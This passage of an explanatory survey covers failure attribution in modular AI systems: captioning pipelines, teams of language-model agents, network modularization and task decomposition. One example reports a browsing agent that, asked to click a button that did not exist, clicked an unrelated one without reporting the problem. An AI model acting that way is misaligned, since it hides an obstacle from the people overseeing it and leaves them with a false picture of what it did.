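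These figures show how much each correction would help, not how much of the failure each component caused. The reranker comes last, so a person who picks the best caption can make up for mistakes in the two earlier components. This works only if one of the top ten captions is good, and for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found no good caption among them. Because people made the corrections, the figures show roughly what an excellent component could achieve, and engineers might not be able to build one.

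### When a better component makes the result worse

For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system's caption described the bear as sitting on top of a computer. When workers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although there was no person in the photograph.

Kästner and colleagues suggest that the system chose a sentence mentioning glasses because the corrected list gave more weight to "glasses". On their account, the language model probably added a person to make the sentence more likely, because it had learned from ordinary captions, in which people wear glasses and teddy bears seldom do. Adding an object that the detector did not list is often useful, because the detector misses things, but it can introduce errors when the detector is accurate.

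This problem also appears in the averages. Correcting only the detector's objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting only its activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Even with a correct verb, the language model could write something like "a woman holding an office". Correcting the detector also made the language of the captions slightly worse, as the table shows.

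Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of corrections, since two entangled components may improve the result only when both change. Three components have eight combinations, counting the original system. Kästner and colleagues mention a self-driving car system with 18 learned models, which would have 262,144 combinations.

### When every component shares the blame

Another caption read "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph contained no blender. The detector listed "blender" with a score of 0.57. The language model then wrote an odd sentence about it, which it ranked only 108th out of 500. The reranker picked that sentence despite the low score for "blender".

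Improving the detector, the language model or the reranker could have prevented the mistake. An engineer who checked the stages in order would trace it to the detector, because its output is the first to contain an error. But the detector is supposed to pass on uncertain guesses, and it gave this one a fairly low score. A better language model might not have written that a blender was on a cake, and a better reranker might have rejected the sentence.

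Kästner and colleagues trace the difficulty to the lack of rules for intermediate outputs. For example, no rule limits the score the detector may give to an object that isn't there. Being able to read what the parts pass to each other is therefore not enough to determine which part is at fault.

### Teams of language-model agents

Many newer systems consist of several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One may plan the work, another browse the web and a third run code. The agents communicate in ordinary language, so a failed run leaves a transcript that people can read.

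Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs by teams of agents in a benchmark, Who&When. The tasks were practical questions that required searching, browsing and calculation. For each of 126 runs, an algorithm had assembled the team, and these runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and lasted up to 130 steps.

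The benchmark asks for the decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent i makes a mistake at step t of a run τ, the mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at that step. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the answer.

Three experts labelled the runs by reading the transcripts. They worked separately and marked the labels they were unsure of, discussed those until they agreed, then checked one another's work. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts initially disagreed about 20% of the time.

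Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the errors in three ways. It could read the whole transcript at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining transcript contained the mistake. These are its average scores over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
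| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole transcript | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Averaged over short and long runs, the best method for finding the faulty agent scored 53.5%, and a different method did best at finding the faulty step, with 14.2%. Even the best method for finding the step barely beat guessing on the short runs. Repeatedly halving the run to find the faulty step works well when someone can tell whether the output at the midpoint is right, but the model was poor at judging this.

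The judgements were more useful when totalled across failures. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failures in Magentic-One. That may be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve first.

### Is there a single faulty step?

A low score can mean that either the judge or the label is wrong. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long runs, they considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these runs, the agents had tried several plans, each failing for a different reason. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, the planning agent told the browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven runs, some of which also had one of these other problems, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

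Scores depended heavily on the quality of the labels. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones, while GPT-4o scored 44% and 24%, respectively. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that uncertain labels can hide most of a better judge's advantage.

Some researchers conclude that the question is badly posed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, and that language models explain failures much better than earlier benchmarks implied. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still blame a single step, but when a failure has several causes and no single correction would make the run succeed, they choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

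Benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and another agent, whose job is to check facts, approves it at step 5. Correcting either step would rescue the run, so Who&When labels the earlier one, step 3, as the fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the fault as the step at which failure becomes inevitable. That would be step 5, because the checker could still have caught the mistake until then. Both answers are reasonable, but the first suggests repairing the agent that invented the fact, and the second suggests repairing the checker.

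Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the errors themselves. Who&When Pro, a successor to the first benchmark, contains 12,326 labels made by replaying the beginning of a run and inserting one error. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in these runs that help predict the label. The paper also found that, on a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 only because it did better on the planted errors. It did worse on the natural errors, which are the ones engineers need to find.

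### Fuller records and newer judges

The Who&When transcripts record what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If an agent searches for flights on the wrong date, its output may not show whether it misread the date or another agent supplied the wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

Chen and colleagues therefore recorded 220 new failures from three systems, including every agent's inputs, instructions and tools. Their default judge, again GPT-4o, could look up any step in the record. With only the agents' outputs, it correctly identified the faulty agent in 54% of runs and the faulty step in 17%. With the full record, those figures rose to 65.9% and 30.3%. The inputs accounted for most of the improvement. The paper doesn't name the model that the failing agents used.

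Letting the judge test its guesses helped a little more. It proposed up to three faulty steps, reran the system with a changed input at each, and examined the next three steps. This raised its accuracy at identifying the faulty step to 33.3%, a gain of about seven runs.

Early mistakes remained hard to find. In Magentic-One, the judge located 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until something that depends on it fails, and by then the transcript contains many later steps that also look wrong.

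*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the earlier steps that supplied its information. A language model then follows this chain forwards and marks where a mistake enters, spreads or gets corrected. The method also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. It selects at most four candidate steps, and the model judges, without rerunning anything, which correction would have prevented the failure.

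Another paper from October 2026 tested much newer models without such a procedure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked them for the faulty step. The two papers report these results on Who&When:

| Judge | Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Tracing the error | 50.0% | 32.8% |
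| GLM-4.7 | Tracing the error | 40.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Tracing the error | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Direct question | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct question | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Direct question | 42.9% | 28.6% |

With a careful procedure, an old model therefore did about as well as some newer models do when asked directly. Both approaches are far better than the original results, but they still miss about half of the errors in short runs and about two-thirds in long ones. Newer models are also better at naming the agent at fault, and Opus 5 was right in 82% of the long runs.

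The comparison is rough. Judging from the percentages they report, Zheng and colleagues tested on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points for the short runs and 18 for the long ones. Both papers also use the old failures, and the agents in the 126 short runs were all GPT-4o, so the results show how well current models diagnose the mistakes of a 2024 model. Stronger agents probably make fewer obvious mistakes, but this benchmark can't show whether the remaining ones are easier or harder to find.

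### Does the judge represent more than it reports?

Zheng and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of seven small open models at the end of every step in a transcript, then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of that activity, to recognize the faulty step. On the short runs, a probe on a Qwen model with seven billion weights found the right step in 47.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the best method of prompting the same model. On the long runs, the probe found it in 28.6% of cases and prompting in 7.1%.

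They conclude that the models often encode the right answer but fail to report it. To test this, they found attention heads that tend to attend to the faulty step and heads that determine which step number the model outputs, then added the first group's choice to the second group's output. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short runs to 30.2% without further training.

The probes have an advantage over the prompted models because they learn from labelled failures. They may have learned what a faulty step usually looks like in this benchmark, or where it tends to occur, instead of reading out a diagnosis already present in the model. A probe on a Qwen model with only half a billion weights still found 36.5% of the faulty steps in short runs, which fits this explanation. So does *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which a small network trained on descriptions of each step,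 with an adjustment for the step's position, outperformed judges based on language models. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's unprocessed internal activity separates faulty steps from others only to a limited extent.

### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the system

A diagnosis based on a transcript is a guess about what would have happened if one step had been different. Ma and colleagues test such guesses with a system that divides a failed run into separate attempts and identifies a suspected mistake in each. The system then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and runs the agents again from there. It does this three times for each suspected mistake.

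With these edits, 17.6% of the reruns succeeded on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on an easier set of questions and 49.0% on mathematics problems. In one group of 99 attempts, the reruns confirmed 16 diagnoses, partly confirmed five and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the new instruction. One refuted diagnosis was that the run failed because the browsing agent did not find a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. When the agent was told to open it, it did so, and the run still failed.

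A rerun can also succeed by luck, since language models give varying answers. Suppose a failed run has a 15% chance of succeeding if the agents try again from the same point without the edit. The test counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of three reruns succeed, which would happen by luck about 6% of the time. Among 99 wrong diagnoses, about six would pass. Rerunning the same stretch without the edit would measure how often reruns succeed by luck.

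Rerunning a system from a saved state does not always reproduce the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and later restored it. They used a fixed set of actions instead of a language model, to rule out variation from the model. Restored copies matched one another at all 24 points. But they differed from the original run at nine points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position as well removed all the differences.

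The error would not have shown up in a comparison of the copies with one another or in the final results, which were the same every time in this experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event rerun the system with only that event changed, and report how closely an unchanged rerun matches the original.

Editing a message fixes one run but not the system, which may make the same mistake next time. Ma and colleagues also describe a lasting repair. In the inconclusive cases, they noticed that the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. They added the missing tool and fixed the handling of PDFs. With edited instructions, the system then solved three tasks that had previously been inconclusive. People hope modular systems will allow this kind of repair, in which engineers find a weak part, understand what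 it lacks and improve it. But the missing abilities here were ordinary software, so the engineers did not have to change anything the language model had learned.

### Replacing the module for one class

Changing what a network has learned is easier if someone can replace one part of it. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) tried this by cutting trained image classifiers into modules, one for each class. To build the module for the digit 7, for example, they ran images of 7s through the network and found which units and connections it used to process them.

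A module built only from these would tend to classify everything as a 7, because it would lack the parts that recognize other digits. Pan and Rajan therefore restored some connections that matter for other classes, then merged all the other outputs into a single "not 7". The result is a small network that only detects whether the input is a 7. An engineer can recombine the modules, or replace the module for one class with one from another network, without retraining the rest.

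Researchers tested a method for dividing neural networks into modules, using small images of digits, letters, clothing and Japanese characters. Networks reassembled from the modules were at least as accurate as the originals. Their later paper, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2022), extended the method to larger image classifiers. Dividing these networks reduced their accuracy by 1.77% on average.

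*Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) repaired classifiers that did badly on one class by adding the module for that class from a stronger network. Precision on the weak class (the share of images given that label that belonged to it) rose by about 12.5% on average. Recall (the share of the class's images that the network recognized) rose by about 2%. Accuracy on the other classes also rose slightly, because fewer of their images received the wrong label.

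This repair worked without damaging the rest of the system, but it requires a better module from somewhere else. The engineer also does not learn why the old module failed.

Here too, more than one module can contribute to an error. Suppose the system runs every module on an image of a 7 and picks the class with the highest score. If the "7" module gives 0.6 and the "3" module gives 0.7, the system outputs 3. The "7" score could be too low, the "3" score too high, or both. Replacing a module can also cause new errors if the replacement gives higher scores in general. A new "1" module might be better than the old one at separating 1s from other digits but give this image 0.65 instead of 0.3. If an engineer had already corrected the "3" module, the system would now output 1, even though the "7" module had not changed.

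### Training for cohesion and coupling

Modules cut from an ordinary trained network tend to be large and to share many weights. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the network during training. The method learns which of a convolutional network's filters (small pattern detectors) to use for each image.

They borrowed two measures from software engineering. Cohesion is how far images of the same class use the same filters, and coupling is how far images of different classes do. Training rewards high cohesion and low coupling as well as correct answers. One way to measure the overlap between two sets of filters, A and B, is

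|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of filters in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose one picture of a cat uses filters 1, 2, 3 and 4, another uses 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a picture of a truck uses 4, 8, 9 and 10. The two cats share three of five filters, an overlap of 0.6. The first cat and the truck share one of seven, an overlap of 0.14. Training needs both terms because a network that used the same filters for every image would have perfect cohesion and the worst possible coupling.

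The modules kept 14.58% of the network's filters on average, about 74% fewer than modules from the best earlier method, which divided networks after training. The new method lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, compared with 2.89 for the earlier one.

Small modules can still overlap. If each of ten modules keeps 14.58% of the filters, their shares add up to 145.8%, so some filters must belong to more than one module. Correcting a shared filter inside the original network would affect every class that uses it. Replacing a whole module avoids this problem, because each module can have its own copy of the shared filters.

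*Improving DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) reduces the overlap further by training the network to activate the same units for images of one class, different units for images of different classes, and few units for each class. The paper reports modules with up to 24 times fewer weights and 37 times less weight overlap than those of earlier methods, without a loss of accuracy. Replacing a module improved accuracy on its class by 12% on average and had little effect on the other classes.

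All these methods divide a network by classes given in advance, so the modules correspond to possible answers rather than to steps in computing an answer. Suppose a network misreads digits with a faint horizontal stroke. The fault may affect the modules for 4, 5 and 7, and no separate module detects strokes. An engineer would have to replace all three and might never learn that they failed for the same reason.

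## Why is it hard to find the right subproblems?

Finding subproblems that fit a task better than its class labels do is hard for four reasons. A designer has to understand much of the solution first, there are too many possible divisions to try, accuracy is little help in choosing the best one, and several divisions can fit the same network equally well.

### Understanding the solution first

Amer and Maul use face recognition as an example. A designer could cut each picture into parts of the face, such as the eyes and the mouth, and give each part to its own module. Or the designer could pass the whole picture through several filters, such as one that picks out edges, and give each filtered copy to its own module. The better choice depends on how to get from pixels to a person's identity, which the designer doesn't understand.

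Dividing a task can help a lot when people do have this understanding. Amer and Maul describe an attempt to replace a hand-designed helicopter control system with a neural network. Training one network to replace the whole system failed, but gradually replacing its components worked. The designers of the original system had already divided the task, so the engineers didn't have to find the division themselves.

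An algorithm can choose the groups instead, usually by clustering similar inputs. But someone still has to decide what makes two inputs similar. If the measure is the brightness of each pixel, photos of two people in the same light may count as more alike than photos of one person in different light. The algorithm would then group the photos by lighting, which may not be a useful division for face recognition. Amer and Maul add that people find it hard to adjust a learned division by hand because they can't observe the reasons behind it.

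Simon (1973) took up the general question in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. A puzzle is well structured because it has a definite starting position, a definite goal and a set of legal moves between them. In an ill-structured problem, such as designing a house, some of these are missing. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) describes the starting point, goal and intermediate states of such problems as incompletely specified. Face recognition has features of both kinds. The training data specify the picture and the right name exactly, but nothing in between, which is where the subproblems would be.

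Simon thought that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that artificial intelligence needs no fundamentally new concepts or techniques to handle the ill-structured kind. Reed's review of more than 40 years of later work supports this view, with the qualification that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured. If Simon is right, a designer can try a rough division of the task, learn from it and revise it, without knowing the whole solution in advance. This only works if there are few enough divisions to try and some way to tell whether one is better than another.

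### Too many ways to divide

There are 115,975 ways to sort ten classes into groups. If the groups have to be pairs, there are 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945, because the first class can go with any of nine others, the next unpaired class with any of seven, and so on. At one minute per training run, an engineer could test every set of pairs in 16 hours and every grouping in about 80 days. With 20 classes there are about 52 trillion groupings, and with 100 classes the number of groupings has 116 digits.

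These figures cover only ways of grouping the answers. A task can also be divided into steps, such as finding strokes before recognizing digits, but nobody can count those divisions without first deciding what could be a step.

Engineers can avoid testing every division if they have a score that a search algorithm can improve step by step. The best-known score for dividing up a network's units is Q, which compares the number of connections inside the parts with the number expected by chance. But Brandes, Delling and colleagues (2008) proved in *On Modularity Clustering* that finding the division with the highest Q is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An earlier version, *Maximizing Modularity is hard* (2006), concludes that every efficient algorithm for this problem is only a heuristic.

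The proof turns a number puzzle into a clustering problem. One such puzzle is to split the numbers 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 into two groups with equal totals. Brandes and colleagues build a network with two tightly connected blocks and an extra node for each number. Each node for a 3 has three connections to each block, and each node for a 2 has two. In the best clustering, each block forms the core of one cluster and each extra node joins one of the two. The first part of Q is the same whichever cluster a node joins, because the same number of connections ends up inside a cluster either way. The second part of Q is best when the clusters have equal weight, which is possible only if the numbers split equally. An algorithm that always found the best clustering quickly could therefore solve such puzzles quickly, and the general version of the puzzle, with many groups, is NP-complete.

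This result is about the worst case, and in practice good heuristics find the best clustering of many real networks within seconds. A more troubling problem is that the division with the highest Q can change for reasons unrelated to how the parts work. Brandes and colleagues give the example of three nodes that are all connected to each other, each with one further node attached. The best clustering consists of three pairs, with a Q of 0.17, while putting all six nodes together scores 0. Adding an identical copy with no connection to the first network doesn't change how the first network works, but the best clustering now treats each copy as a single cluster, with a Q of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for six pairs.

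### Accuracy gives little guidance

A simpler approach is to try several divisions and keep the one that gives the most accurate network. This would produce readable parts if accuracy depended on them. Jacobs and colleagues thought that a single network trained on different subtasks would generally learn slowly and generalize badly because of strong interference. *One Network Fits All?* (Agarwala, Das and colleagues, 2021) examined whether this has to happen.

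In their setting, each input has two parts, a code c that identifies the task and the data x for that task. In the "what" and "where" experiment, for example, c would be the signal that indicates which question to answer. With k tasks, the network has to learn the combined function

g(c, x) = I₁(c) f₁(x) + I₂(c) f₂(x) + … + I_k(c) f_k(x),

where fᵢ is the right answer for task i, and Iᵢ(c) is 1 if the code belongs to task i and 0 otherwise. Agarwala and colleagues proved that an ordinary network with one wide hidden layer can learn this function by gradient descent if the codes are well separated and each fᵢ is smooth enough. The amount of data it needs is at most the sum of what the tasks need separately, multiplied by a factor that grows as a power of k and of the required precision.

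The formula has a separate term for each task, but the network doesn't need a separate part for each. The theory even covers networks in which training changes only the weights after the hidden layer. The hidden units in these networks keep their random starting weights, so they can't have learned to specialize, but the networks still learn every task.

Learning takes more data when the codes are more complicated. Suppose a decision tree identifies the task by checking h of d yes-or-no attributes in turn, which can distinguish 2ʰ tasks. The amount of data needed then includes a factor of about dʰ. With ten attributes, this factor is about 1,000 for eight tasks and a million for 64. Agarwala and colleagues also showed that growth of this kind is unavoidable, assuming that a standard problem in learning theory is as hard as researchers believe. The theorem doesn't cover every combination of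 tasks, because some combined functions are too hard for any method to learn efficiently.

Their experiments fit the theory. When they trained a single network on separate clusters of points, each with its own labelling rule, the error rose only slightly as they added clusters. Another network learned to answer database queries, such as the sum of a column over all rows that meet certain conditions. It explained 92% to 95% of the variation in the answers, whether a query had one condition or five.

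These results show that separate parts need not make a network more accurate, but they don't show that ordinary networks lack such parts. Most networks do change their hidden units during training, and Agarwala and colleagues leave open whether a monolithic network must contain parts that perform identifiable simple computations. Sometimes a readable division is more accurate, as when Krishnamurthy and Watkins assigned pairs of digits to experts, but ordinary training didn't find that division. A designer who keeps the most accurate of several divisions may therefore be choosing for reasons unrelated to whether a person can read the parts.

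### Many explanations for one network

Even when a network does its task perfectly, there may be no single right way to divide up what it does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

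A network could build this function from simpler ones in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second", and accept either. The choice matters for debugging because only the first method has a part that detects "both".

Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network and ran each one on its own. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to read its units as logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the units' activity. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

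They also worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network where each might be running. To test a candidate, they changed the units that supposedly stored an intermediate result and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

Larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one reading in the search from circuits, and fewer than 2% did in the search from algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of readings, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

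The practical problem is probably smaller than the counts suggest. Some of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two, and when the same algorithm appears in two places, Méloux and colleagues count it as two conflicting explanations. The circuit test also checks only whether a circuit is sufficient. Requiring circuits to be necessary as well would rule out some candidates.

These are also toy networks, but the problem persisted in a somewhat larger one that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Méloux and colleagues could search only its last few layers, and they found 3,209 valid circuits there. They argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in large models should explain why.

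Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest either using stricter tests or accepting several explanations, as long as each predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Accepting several is reasonable for many purposes. But an engineer who wants to repair a fault may have two explanations that make the same predictions on every input tested so far and yet imply changes to different units. The engineer would then have to try both repairs.

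### When data can reveal the modules

*Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) works out conditions under which the right modules can be recovered. It studies a "teacher" network built from M modules, each of which is a table of weights. For each task, the teacher scales a few of these tables and adds them together, such as 0.6 times module 1 plus 0.7 times module 2, and uses the result as its first layer. A "student" network with the same design is given the inputs and outputs for each task, but not which modules were combined or in what amounts.

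Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve every new combination of modules if three main conditions hold:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- No group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, and no more.

The second condition is less obvious than the others. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Every module appears in training, but the student will probably fail on a task that combines 1 with 6. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so the student may learn one order for modules 1 to 3 and a different one for modules 4 to 6. Adding modules from the two groups would then mix up the weights of unrelated units. Adding training tasks that combine 3 with 4 solves the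 problem, because the student then has to use the same order for all six modules. Training on these five pairs is enough for the student to handle all 15 possible pairs, and larger combinations too.

The third condition prevents the student from giving every training task its own module, which would fit the data without capturing what the tasks share. In experiments, the student learned better with slightly more capacity than the teacher. But when tasks only switched modules on or off, recovery got noticeably worse once the student had more than twice as many modules or eight times as many hidden units as the teacher.

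Even under ideal conditions, the student recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation. Each of its modules may mix several of the teacher's, much as a single unit can mix shape and position. The student is guaranteed to handle any new combination of the teacher's modules, but its own modules may still be hard to interpret, and an engineer who removed one could damage several functions. Schug and colleagues leave the interpretability of such modules to future research. They also assume unlimited data for each task and can't guarantee that gradient descent will find the solution.

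*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) aims for a stronger kind of recovery in language models. It gives sufficient conditions for identifying the separate skills behind a model's reasoning, and the mechanisms that pass information between them, up to a relabelling of each part. Under these conditions, each recovered part would match one true part instead of a mixture. But both papers assume that a set of modules produced the data, and nobody knows whether that is true for a poorly understood task.

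Finding the right subproblems is much easier if the designer already knows where they meet. Qian and colleagues trained networks on functions of two inputs that first transform each input separately, then add the results and transform the sum. One network sent each input through its own block of units before combining the signals, so the division was built in and training only had to learn the parts. When the target was a bell-shaped function, each block learned a quadratic function of its input, which is the right component. This network also gave good answers far outside the range of its training data.

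### Criteria for choosing a division

Researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing between ways of dividing a task into subproblems. These criteria work well when candidates already exist, but they don't generate new candidates.

Parnas advised programmers to hide each design decision that is likely to change inside its own module. In face recognition, the camera may change, so one module could convert pictures to a standard format. The list of people to recognize may also change, so another module could store it. But the comparison of faces would remain a single module, because nobody can list the design decisions involved in it. The criterion therefore separates the part of the task that people don't understand from the rest, but doesn't divide that part any further.

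*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. Someone walking from work to the post office might first head for a familiar café on the way. If every junction offers three choices, a blind search ten steps deep may have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. If the café is halfway, two searches of five steps each consider only 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

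In their model, a task is a map of places, or "states", and the connections between them. Planning a route π from s to a subgoal z takes a certain amount of search time t. The value of using that subgoal is

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) × (−|π| − t),

where |π| is the length of the route and P is the probability that the search algorithm returns that route after that time. Suppose the direct route to the post office has a length of 6 and takes 40 units of search, for a value of −46. Going through the café requires a route of length 3 with 5 units of search, then one of length 4 with 7 units, for a total of −19. The café is the better plan although the walk is longer.

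For a set of subgoals Z and a final goal g, the value of starting at s is that of the best sequence of subgoals:

V(s, g) = max over z of [R(s, z) + V(z, g)],

where z can be any subgoal in Z or the goal itself, and V(g, g) = 0. The value of the whole decomposition is the average of V(s, g) over all the journeys a person might have to make. It depends on the search algorithm as well as the map. For a random walk, a subgoal can make planning slower, because the walk might have reached the goal without passing through it.

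Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people, who each learned one of 30 maps with eight places. After making 30 longer journeys, mixed with short ones, participants said which places they would use as subgoals. The table uses a χ² statistic to show how much better than random choice each model explained their answers to the most direct question. Three of the rows show models based on how much computation planning takes with a particular search algorithm.

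| Model | Improvement over random choice |
| --- | --- |
| How often a place lies on the shortest routes | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, search that goes one step deeper each time | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, search that spreads out evenly | 4,413 |
| Division that gives the shortest description of the best routes | 3,930 |
| Division into densely connected regions | 3,679 |
| How often the participant had visited a place | 3,223 |
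| Planning cost, random walk | 687 |

With a suitable search algorithm, the model of planning effort matched people's choices well, and clearly better than dividing the map into densely connected regions, which is close to the idea behind Q. A rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many shortest routes, matched them better still. It tends to pick the same places as the second model in the table, so people may use it as a shortcut. The evidence depends mostly on what participants reported. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken one through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance.

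The formula can rank subgoals on these maps because the map is known and there are only eight places to choose from. Even so, Correa and colleagues note that finding the best decomposition by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. Unless a person estimates them from experience, the rule of thumb also requires the shortest routes between all pairs of places, so the person needs many of the solutions in order to choose the subproblems. The effort can be worthwhile if the same subgoals help with many later journeys. But a task like face recognition has no such map, and its designer would first have to decide what counts as a place.

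In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) try to recover a task's structure by pruning a trained network. They remove the hidden units that matter least, retrain the network and repeat until it can no longer match its original accuracy. Then they go back to the last version that could and continue in smaller steps. They then remove individual connections in the same way. Finally, an algorithm groups the units in each layer that feed the same later units, and joins groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections run between them.

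The method looks for subproblems that use separate inputs and for subproblems whose results the network uses in several places. The second kind is narrower than the reuse Csordás and colleagues looked for, because it excludes applying the same operation to different inputs.

Patil and colleagues tested the method mainly on logical functions they had built from known parts. It usually found the parts when the network had more layers than the function had levels. It did less well when two parts shared many of their inputs, or when the network used a part's result only a few times. In another test, where each network classified two handwritten digits at once, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 networks.

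A harder task combined the two digits through several logical functions. The method reliably found the three modules closest to the outputs, but it found the two input modules only in deeper networks and rarely separated the units in the middle layers. An engineer would most need help with those middle layers, because the inputs and outputs already have names.

The result also depends on choices the designer makes beforehand. For a function with five levels, networks with enough layers revealed all three kinds of part, while shallower ones merged the middle and final parts into one. The shallow networks computed the same function, so their structure was different but still valid. Patil and colleagues also used different thresholds for grouping units in the logical functions and in the digit tasks. They could check the results against a structure they already knew, but an engineer with an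 unfamiliar task would have no such structure to help choose the number of layers or the thresholds.

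## Can language models decompose tasks that people cannot?

A language model can divide a task into subproblems in seconds and describe them in ordinary words, even if nobody has divided that task before. The division may help the system succeed and may also show a person how the system reached its answer, but evidence for one benefit is not evidence for the other.

### Asking a model for subproblems

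Most methods have a model break a question into subquestions, answer each one and combine the answers. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version. The prompt (the text the model receives) includes worked examples of how to divide a question. In one example, Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The first step is to find how many Anna has, and the second is to use that answer to find the total.

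Zhou and colleagues compared their method with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without listing subproblems first. When a version of GPT-3 had to join the last letters of 12 words, their method raised accuracy from 31.8% to 74.0%. On written commands such as "look thrice after jump", it raised accuracy from 16.2% to 99.7%. But on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%.

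Mathematics problems are often harder to divide than lists and commands. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every mathematics problem it had failed if a person wrote the decomposition. They add that knowing how to divide a problem into simpler ones essentially amounts to solving it. Designers of modular networks face the same circularity. The examples also didn't transfer well to other kinds of problems. For instance, those for mathematics did not teach the model to divide a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

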